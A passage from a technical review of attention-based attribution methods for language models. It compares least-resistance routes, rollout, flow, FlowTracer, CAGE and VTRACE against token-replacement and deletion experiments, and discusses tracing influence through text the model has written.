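3. Repeat step 2 until the embeddings have values.

In the three-token graph, the resistances to C2 from layer 1 are 1/0.05 = 20 for A1, 1/0.35 = 2.86 for B1 and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for C1. From A0, the route through A1 has a resistance of 1 + 20 = 21, the route through B1 has 3.33 + 2.86 = 6.19, and the route through C1 has 40 + 1.67 = 41.67. The best route goes through B1, so A scores 1/6.19, or 0.16. The table compares this with two other ways to score a single route, by its weakest link (the *widest path*) and by the product of its weights:

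| Source | Least resistance | Widest path | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

All three scores rank the tokens the same way here, but they can give different best routes. Suppose two routes differ only in two layers, where the first has two attention links with mixed weights of 0.1 each, and the second has an attention link of 0.04 and a residual link of 0.5. The first route is better by resistance (20 against 27) and by weakest link (0.1 against 0.04), but the second is better by product (0.02 against 0.01). A single very weak link adds a lot of resistance (100 for a weight of 0.01), whereas every additional moderate link lowers the product.

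To explain why the best route predicts influence better than all the routes together, Jin and colleagues suggest that content travels along a few strong routes, while the many weak routes from early tokens add up to little more than a position effect. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments test only whether the score works.

### Twelve tokens in each prompt

The experiments used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were synthetic. In the simplest task, the prompt contained records such as "river: M" among background prose, and the model had to give the letter for one key. In another, every key appeared twice with different letters, and the model had to give the letter listed first. In the *two-hop* task, a key led to a word and that word led to a letter. The remaining prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs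 from SQuAD, a standard reading test, with one-word answers that the model had to copy.

For each prompt, they chose 12 tokens. In the synthetic tasks, these came from the records needed for the answer, from other records and from the background prose. They replaced each token with another of the same kind, such as an unused letter for a letter, and measured how far the answer's logit moved relative to the logit of a letter that never appeared as a value. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability instead. They did this twice for each token, with different replacements, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. In one respect, this measures influence better than deletion would, because the altered prompt is still an ordinary prompt of the same form.

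Jin and colleagues first planned to use *effective resistance*, which lets current spread over every route. In exploratory runs, this barely predicted the effects, and the single best route predicted them much better. They then settled the code, the sample sizes and the rule for success before measuring any effects on new prompts. The rule required the new score to beat rollout, flow and closeness to the answer position in every dataset, with the 95 per cent confidence interval for each difference above zero. The score met this standard in all 27 comparisons, over nine datasets of 64 prompts each.

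The table gives the average rank correlation with the measured effects, by task:

| Task | Prompts | Agreement of two replacements | Least resistance | Closeness | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
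| SQuAD | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine datasets, the least-resistance score had correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the average of two replacements of the same token, and none of the three baselines exceeded 0.37. The measurements are noisy, since the two replacements correlated with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71. The fair comparison with that range is the score's correlation with a single replacement, which was 0.48 to 0.63. Averaging two replacements removes some of the noise, so a perfect score could reach roughly 0.86 to 0.91 against the average, and the least-resistance score is still well below that.

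Much of the correlation comes from separating relevant tokens from filler. In the synthetic tasks, a score that only marked which tokens were in the needed records would have had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the effects, higher than that of the least-resistance score. Among the other tokens, the least-resistance score's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. The effects there were small, and those of two different replacements correlated at only 0.29 to 0.43.

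On SQuAD, the score ranked the answer word first among the 12 in 115 of 128 prompts. An auditor could have found the right word every time by searching the paragraph for the model's answer, because every answer occurred exactly once in the paragraph and Jin and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly. The more useful result is that after they set aside the answer word and the words in its sentence that also appeared in the question, the score still had a correlation of 0.44 in one model and 0.42 in the other, about as high as the agreement between two replacements of those words.

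The choice of 12 tokens probably raised the correlations too, because relevant words made up a far larger share of the sample than of the prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the effects of changing tokens with scores from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients while scaling the input up from a baseline. In ten examples from each of two models, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have scores close to zero and noise largely determines their order.

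Weighting each link by the length of its value vector did not improve the correlations, which is surprising given the evidence that attention weights misrepresent what links carry. The correlations stayed about the same on synthetic tasks and fell on SQuAD, from 0.68 to 0.57 and from 0.67 to 0.65. The sample may explain this, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that weights in BERT were most misleading for separators and punctuation, and the 12 tokens here were words and letters.

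### Scores that mostly measure position

In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Sorting the tokens by position would give the same ranking without running the model. In the Llama model, flow's correlation with closeness to the answer was −0.67 to −0.55, where a negative value means that earlier tokens score higher. Rollout's correlation ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all the datasets, and effective resistance's from −0.96 to −0.89. In the exploratory runs, the least-resistance score correlated only weakly with position (0.19 and 0.09).

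The relevant records could be almost anywhere, so the measured effects were nearly unrelated to position and flow's correlations with them were close to zero. This result depends on how the prompts were arranged. The two-hop prompts put all the prose before the records, so the relevant tokens were always near the end. Closeness alone then reached a correlation of 0.50, and flow, which ranks tokens in the opposite order, got −0.50. If the prose had come after the records, flow would probably have seemed to work well. A good result for rollout or flow is therefore hard to interpret unless the experiment varies where the relevant text appears.

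Jin and colleagues also computed the scores using only the first few layers of the graph. With two layers, rollout favoured late tokens (a position correlation of 0.59), because the residual links keep much of the last token's share in place. With all 28 layers, it favoured early tokens (−0.66). Effective resistance already favoured early tokens with two layers (−0.50), and did so strongly with four (−0.79). The experiments used the standard versions of the scores, which don't correct for position, so they don't rule out that such a correction could help.

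### Few of the tests need long paths

These experiments provide little evidence about influence that passes through intermediate tokens, because the best route from the token that held the answer nearly always jumped straight to the last token. For Qwen3 on the synthetic tasks, 87 per cent of the jumps happened at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models or layer 25 of 36 in the larger one.

Since the route is usually so short, a useful comparison is a simpler score that needs no graph: the largest attention weight that the last token gives a source in any layer. This score trailed the least-resistance score by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the dataset, and the difference was statistically clear in eight of the nine. So the graph adds something, but the gain need not come from longer paths. Each residual link has a resistance between 1 and 2, depending on how much the token attends to itself. If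 a source gives itself a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05 in 20 layers, the route's resistance falls by 11.4, as much as if the attention weight of the jump rose from 0.05 to 0.07. Some of the score's advantage could therefore come from tokens' attention to themselves, and the size of that effect depends on the arbitrary choice to mix attention and the residual connection equally.

The score also favors routes with few jumps. In the example with two routes, raising the weaker attention link from 0.04 to 0.06 lowers that route's resistance from 27 to 18.7, below the 20 of the route with two attention links of 0.1. A direct link can therefore win even when each link of an indirect route is stronger. Softmax always produces a direct link, however weak, so a single jump doesn't prove that the model used no intermediate token. Jin and colleagues describe the common jump layer as a hypothesis about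 where the model reads the answer. Knocking out attention at that layer, as Geva and colleagues did for facts about a subject, would test this hypothesis.

Replacing other tokens is a better test than replacing the answer. In a record such as "river: M", replacing "river" probably matters because the model can no longer match the record to the question. The word may affect the last token mainly by changing the state at "M", which the last token then attends to. Such a route needs at least two jumps, but the figures on jumps cover only the token that holds the answer.

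The two-hop task comes closest to requiring a path, since the model has to get from the key to an intermediate word and from there to the letter. The least-resistance score reached 0.68, and the measurements were unusually reliable. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only 34 prompts in two Qwen3 models, and closeness reached 0.50 because of the layout alone. The result also doesn't show that the score found the right intermediate steps, since the score could rank all the tokens in both records highly because the last token attended to each of them directly.

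The experiment was also narrow in other ways. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, 448 of the 576 prompts were synthetic, and every answer was a single token. An answer that combines several retrieved documents could depend on longer chains, and the experiment doesn't show how well a single route would describe them.

### Average influence and the influence of one word

These results may seem to conflict with those of Herasimchyk and colleagues, who found that a rollout using the measured residual mixture closely matched average influence by position, with a distance of 0.09. Their two ways of measuring influence, by gradients and by setting embeddings to zero, differed from each other by 0.06, so there was little room for a better fit.

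A score can fit the average perfectly without being informative about a particular text. Suppose every text has three tokens, one of which accounts for 80 per cent of the influence and the others for 10 per cent each. If the important token is equally often first, second or third, the average influence is a third at every position. A score that always gives each token a third would match this average but could never identify the important token. Averaging over a thousand texts removes most of the differences in content that Jin and colleagues tried to predict within each prompt.

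The two papers also tested different versions of rollout. Jin and colleagues used the even split, which fitted the averages badly as well. Measuring the mixture instead would probably reduce the drift toward early tokens, but the score would still sum very many weak routes, so its ranking within a prompt might improve only a little. This would be easy to test, since the mixture can be measured separately for each text. Herasimchyk and colleagues computed rollout text by text in an appendix, but only to check that averaging the layers first gave nearly the same profile.

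The measured U-shaped influence is consistent with the flat relation to position in the replacement experiments. In ordinary text, the next word often depends on the last few words, which raises average influence near the end. The replacement experiments deliberately placed the needed information elsewhere.

### Where other tests disagree

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for rollout. The researchers used activation patching to replace what chosen tokens supplied to the predicting position with values from a reference run. Across 2,000 examples, rollout's rank correlation with the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability was 0.49 in GPT-J and 0.47 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues found rollout correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37. The two experiments may be measuring different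 things, because the patching seems to capture only what a token supplies directly to the predicting position, whereas replacing a token changes every route. The positions of the important words could also matter, since rollout depends strongly on position.

Another test in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Each prompt joined a passage from an unrelated story to a passage containing the answer to a science question. A method's result is the sum of its scores on the words needed for the answer minus the sum of its scores on the story. Rollout did worse than the nine other methods in all four models, with results from −0.39 to −0.52. However, the story always came first, so any method that favours early tokens would do badly. The figures also need checking. Each method's scores on a prompt are supposed to sum to 1, so no result can exceed 1, but the table lists results between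 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA.

HETA had correlations of 0.78 and 0.75 with the patching results. It multiplies a version of rollout, weighted by vector length, by two other quantities: the curvature of the prediction as the token's embedding changes, and the measured change in the output when the token is masked. HETA already includes the result of an intervention on each token, so it should predict another intervention well, but it also loses the speed that makes attention scores attractive. Without the rollout factor, the correlation in GPT-J was only 0.53, so rollout contributed useful information in this test.

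Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, got a much poorer result for rollout from 350 SQuAD questions and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the paragraph. They also hid tokens from attention one after another, starting with either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked, and compared how similar the model's answers remained to the originals. A larger difference between the two orders is better:

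| Method | Finding the answer tokens | Difference when hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| Strongest attention, multiplied over layers | 0.601 | 0.315 |

AttnLRP passes credit backward through the whole network, using special rules for attention. Lan and colleagues' method, in the last row, uses only the attention weights from the token currently producing output to each input token. It takes the largest weight over the heads in each layer, mixes it with a constant, and multiplies the results over all the layers. It did about as well as AttnLRP, even though it doesn't trace routes through other input tokens. The figures for finding the answer are inflated, though, because they use the best step during generation, which can't be chosen without knowing the answer.

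This method gives high scores to tokens that get even weak attention in many layers, while the least-resistance score usually depends on one strong link in one layer. With the constant that Lan and colleagues chose, a token scores about 47,000 times as high as one that gets no attention if it has a weight of 0.1 in each of 32 layers, but only 5 times as high if it has a weight of 1 in one layer and 0 in the others. Both methods did well on SQuAD, perhaps because the answer word gets strong attention in several layers, so these tests don't settle which assumption about how the model uses a token is better.

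AtMan did poorly even though it is an intervention. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) suppresses one token at a time by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1 in every head and layer, then measures how much worse the model predicts the target text. For images, where several tokens often show parts of the same object, it suppresses similar tokens together. One possible reason for the weak results is that attention scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it. For example, a score of −2 becomes −0.2. If the only other token has a score of 2, the suppressed token's weight increases from 0.02 to 0.10. AtMan therefore doesn't cleanly test what happens when the model stops attending to a token.

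Averaging the heads may also cause disagreement. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that attention averaged across heads predicted the effects of removing text quite badly in the small model Phi-3.5-mini. One head attended to the three field-goal distances that the model was about to mention, while others attended to unrelated words. Jin and colleagues averaged the heads and still got good results, but only in Qwen3 and Llama models, so their score may not work as well in a model like Phi.

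Cohen-Wang and colleagues addressed this by learning how much weight to give each head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid a random half of the input tokens from attention 32 times. They then fitted one coefficient per head, so that a weighted sum of attention weights predicted how the probability of the model's response changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes less time than a single run. On new examples, the learned score did as well as methods that perform many ablations for every response. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

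The evaluation also covers redundant information, whose effect is missed when replacing one token or passage at a time. Each token or passage has an even chance of being hidden, so both copies of a repeated fact are hidden in about a quarter of the runs, and their combined effect can be measured. The method uses only direct attention from the response to the input, without multiplying attention across layers or following paths. It was still useful on HotpotQA, where questions require information from two passages. Keeping only the passages it scored highest improved the models' answers.

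## Graphs over text the model has written

Every answer in the replacement experiments was a single token, but many models now write long answers, often with a chain of reasoning before the result. They produce one token at a time and add it to the input before computing the next. An early token can therefore affect a later one both through attention and by changing which words the model writes in between.

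*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and tomorrow she wants to read half of what remains. The model writes "120 − 36 = 84" and then "84 ÷ 2 = 42". The "120" in the question probably matters to the answer mainly because it led the model to write "84".

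### Dependence through the choice of a word

Suppose we trace backward from the state that produced "42". The graph covers one *forward pass*, a single run of the network over the text so far, and every path in it ends at an embedding. One of these is the embedding of the written "84", which the graph treats as if the user had typed it. The state that produced "84" is the top-layer state of the token before it, the equals sign. Nothing attends to top-layer states, so this state has no outgoing links and is not on any path to the answer. To include it, we would have to add links connecting the embedding of each token the model wrote to the top-layer state that produced it.

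This extra link is also the only way for information to get from a high layer back to a low one. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) points out that the link is narrow, since a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. But it lets a computation continue beyond a single pass, in which information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that the longest flows of information have to go through the written reasoning.

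The link also behaves differently from attention, and no attention weight describes its effect. If a change to the prompt lowers the probability of "84" from 0.99 to 0.6 but the model still writes "84", the next embedding is exactly the same. If the model writes "104" instead, everything after it may change.

A trace can be much less useful if it ignores the link between a token the model has written and the earlier text that led the model to write it. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to trace Qwen3 8B's answers when it had to find several items scattered through a long text. The model's written reasoning received about 80 per cent of the credit, rising to over 90 per cent as the reasoning got longer. The share of prompt tokens holding the needed items that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26 per cent to below 10 per cent, even though the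 ranking left out tokens the model had written.

### One node per token

Some methods keep the graph small for texts of thousands of tokens by using one node per token and averaging the attention weights over both layers and heads. Averaging over layers discards their order, so the graph can contain paths that information could never have taken.

Take three tokens A, B and C and two layers, with these attention weights (rounding very small ones to zero):

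| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's weight on A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C's weight on B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

C draws on B in layer 1, but B draws on A only in layer 2, so nothing from A reaches C through B. Yet the averaged graph has a path from A through B to C, and the product of its weights is 0.16. If we swap the two layers, information does pass along this path and the true product is 0.64, but the averaged graph stays the same. Averaging also removes the limit on path length, so a path can have hundreds of links in a model with 36 layers.

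If the model wrote C itself, directly after B, then B's final state determined which word C would be. That state includes material from A, so A may have affected C through the choice of word. The weight of 0.16 doesn't measure this effect, because part of the weight comes from C's attention to B, which the model computed after it had written C.

### FlowTracer

FlowTracer, the method of Dong and colleagues, uses a graph of this kind to find the written tokens that connect a question to its answer. It averages the attention weights over all heads in the middle third of the layers. Call the averaged weight that a later token k gives an earlier token i Wᵢₖ. The method then has three steps:

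1. Give the answer a potential h of 1 and work backward. Every other token's potential is h(i) = Σ Wᵢₖ h(k), summed over all later tokens k. It measures how much of token i's influence can reach the answer.
2. Replace each weight by W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i). The new weights on the links leaving a token sum to 1, and links that lead nowhere near the answer shrink toward zero.
3. Divide one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and pass it forward along the new weights: f(k) = Σ f(i) W′ᵢₖ.

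Suppose the question is one token Q, the model writes X and Y, and the answer is Z. With the weights below, the potentials are 1 for Z, 0.2 for Y, 0.5 for X and 0.5 for Q:

| Link | Weight W | W × potential of the later token | New weight W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q → X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Q → Y | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Q → Z | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| X → Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| X → Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
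| Y → Z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

X receives a flow of 0.6. Y receives 0.16 from Q and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from X, for a total of 0.28. Y attends strongly to both earlier tokens, but the answer gives Y little weight, so little of the flow passes through it.

FlowTracer adds up path products, as rollout does, rather than computing maximum flow as its name suggests. It scores a token by the share of the total path weight that passes through it. The four paths from Q to Z have a total weight of 0.5, and the two that pass through X have a combined weight of 0.3, so X scores 60 per cent.

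The reweighting leaves some bias caused by the shape of the graph, although Dong and colleagues argue that it removes this bias. If every token divides its attention equally among all earlier tokens, much as in Chowdhury's null model, a random walk backward from the answer lands on position k with probability 1/k, because the first position it reaches among the first k is equally likely to be any of them. The token's flow equals this probability, so position 100 would get 0.01 and position 400 only 0.0025, regardless of the text.

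The graph also leaves out the step in which the model chooses each token. The model chose "84" using the state at the equals sign, so the weights into the equals sign help explain why it wrote "84". The weights into "84" only show what that token's state drew on after the model had written it.

### Hiding the high-flow tokens

To test the scores, Dong and colleagues took Qwen3-4B's answers to 500 GSM8K questions and cut each one at a random point. They hid 20 per cent of the tokens before the cut from later attention and had the model write the rest again:

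| Hidden tokens | Final answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Because the model rewrites the text, this test includes effects that act through the model's choice of words. In the problem about Julie, hiding high-flow tokens led the model to write that 120 pages were left, and it answered 120. When low-flow tokens were hidden instead, it reached 42 by a different method.

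The model picked its words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even with nothing hidden. The table doesn't include a control run with nothing hidden, but chance probably explains no more than the 14.9 per cent in the low-flow row. The gap between the high-flow and low-flow rows is far too large to be chance. The changes in correctness are smaller because many answers went from one wrong number to another. For high-flow tokens this happened in 31 per cent of cases, counting unreadable answers as wrong, which is a high rate for school maths.

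It is harder to tell what the high-flow tokens contribute, because most of them are punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and repeated variable names. Nouns and verbs mostly have low flow. Dong and colleagues suggest that a punctuation mark collects information from the text before it and passes it on, which is plausible because a full stop's state can hold a summary of its sentence. But punctuation marks are also common attention sinks, and hiding a sink can disrupt a model even if the sink held no information about the problem. In one example with tokens hidden, the model wrote that a man cycling to work "rides 25 times every day". Either lost information or general disruption could have caused this.

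A better control would hide other punctuation marks that received just as much attention but had low flow. The test also doesn't compare these tokens with ones chosen by raw attention, so it doesn't show that following paths helped to find the important tokens.

FlowTracer is mainly intended for training. Dong and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and gave the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest flow 1.5 times the usual weight. With answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 43.4 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for ordinary training and 41.3 per cent when raw attention chose the tokens. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 37.1 per cent with ordinary training to 39.4 per cent with FlowTracer, but it also reached 38.8 per cent when only punctuation and similar tokens got the extra weight.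 These gains make the flow scores useful for training, but they don't establish that information followed the paths in the graph.

### Scoring every written token

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph that does cover the choice of words. Their method, CAGE, takes any existing attribution method and applies it to every written token in turn, scoring how much each earlier token affected the model's choice. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the links into each written token sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these links and I is the identity matrix, the sum over all paths is

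A (I − A)⁻¹

Suppose an answer gets 0.8 of its score from R, a sentence the model wrote earlier, and 0.2 from prompt sentence P2. R in turn gets 0.75 of its score from prompt sentence P1 and 0.25 from P2. The usual approach counts only direct scores from the prompt, so P2 gets all the credit. CAGE also counts influence that passes through R, so P1 gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and P2 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

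Walker and Ewetz worked with whole sentences and compared CAGE with direct scores from five attribution methods in four Llama and Qwen models. One test used maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted and measured *coverage*, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most.

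The coverage measure is weak, however. In their published example, the odd-numbered sentences are relevant and the rest are filler. A score that gave every sentence the same credit would get full coverage there, because each relevant sentence would have at least half of an equal share. Adding up paths tends to even out scores, so that alone could explain part of the gain.

The deletion tests are more convincing. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets. The average improvement was 16 per cent on the maths problems and 11 per cent on the other two datasets, but some differences were as small as 0.185 against 0.184.

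CAGE drops negative scores, which represent evidence against a word, because when Walker and Ewetz kept them and skipped the rescaling, the path sums grew very large and changed sign repeatedly. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs by dividing up the change in the response's log-probability when the context is masked. On retrieval tasks, it found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues.

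FlashTrace, which was designed to be fast, scores each token's contribution to the answer, then traces all the written tokens back together in one further step, weighted by their scores. Tracing 5,000 written tokens took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for information flow routes applied token by token. On one question-answering dataset, tracing every written token separately gave slightly better results (0.116 against 0.128 in a deletion test, where lower is better) but took about 16 times as long. Most of the benefit on that dataset came from following the written text back one step.

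*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to whole conversations, tracing an assistant's reply back through its earlier replies. Direct attribution assigned a score to fewer than 20 per cent of the true sources two steps back, while the recursive version did so for more than 50 per cent at every distance. Recursion also helped a method that only compares the meaning of texts, raising the share of sources it found from 58.5 to 80.7 per cent on one dataset. A good result from a recursive method is therefore not necessarily evidence that its attention links are right.

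### Tracing evidence in an image

When a model reasons in writing about an image, its answer may depend more on the words it has written than on direct attention to the image. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Tracing the Evidence* with a question whose answer depended on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through words the model had written, such as "wearing" and "badge", raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

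The VTRACE method scores a link by how far a source's contribution points in the same direction as the attention block's whole output. It first subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens or all text tokens, which leaves the part specific to the source. It then averages the links over layers and adds up all paths with a formula much like CAGE's. Finally, it masks the image, the text and both together, and uses the measured effects to put image and text scores on the same scale.

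Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including rollout, FlashTrace and FlowTracer, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. They removed or restored image and text tokens in order of rank, highest first, and measured the probability of the original response. Across the benchmarks, VTRACE improved on the best earlier results by 18.0 per cent for removal and 7.1 per cent for restoration. Its restoration score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without the indirect paths, but only to 0.602 without the final scaling.

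Jin and colleagues found the opposite, that the best single route predicted influence better than all routes together. The two results may both be right, because their prompts had one-token answers, which a model could often get by attending directly to the right word. A written explanation can mention the same part of an image many times, and a single path would miss most of those mentions. Still, VTRACE averages over layers, so some of the paths it adds up may be impossible. Its links, like FlowTracer's, also describe what a word's state drew on after the model had written that word. The removal test can't detect either problem because it checks only rankings.

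### Fixed text and rewritten text

Yuan and colleagues kept the response fixed while they removed parts of the input. This measures how much less likely each original word becomes, given the original words before it, but not what would happen if the model wrote a different word and continued from there. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They remove one step of a fixed chain of reasoning at a time and measure the probability of the later steps, which takes far less computation than having the model write new ones.

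In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on 20 chains of reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model. With the text fixed, they hid one sentence at a time from all later attention and measured the effect on each later sentence. They also had the model write 100 new continuations from the same point, and compared those that kept the original sentence to those that began with a different one. The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Random variation explains some of the disagreement, but the measures also differ because only rewriting includes effects that pass through new words.

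Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences containing calculations shifted the answer most when they interrupted the model and made it answer at once. When they let it continue writing, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more, probably because they determined which calculations came next.

An auditor tracing Julie's answer would face the same choice. If we change the book to 140 pages but leave the written "84" in place, the model will probably still answer 42. If we let it write the reasoning again, it should get 104 and then 52.
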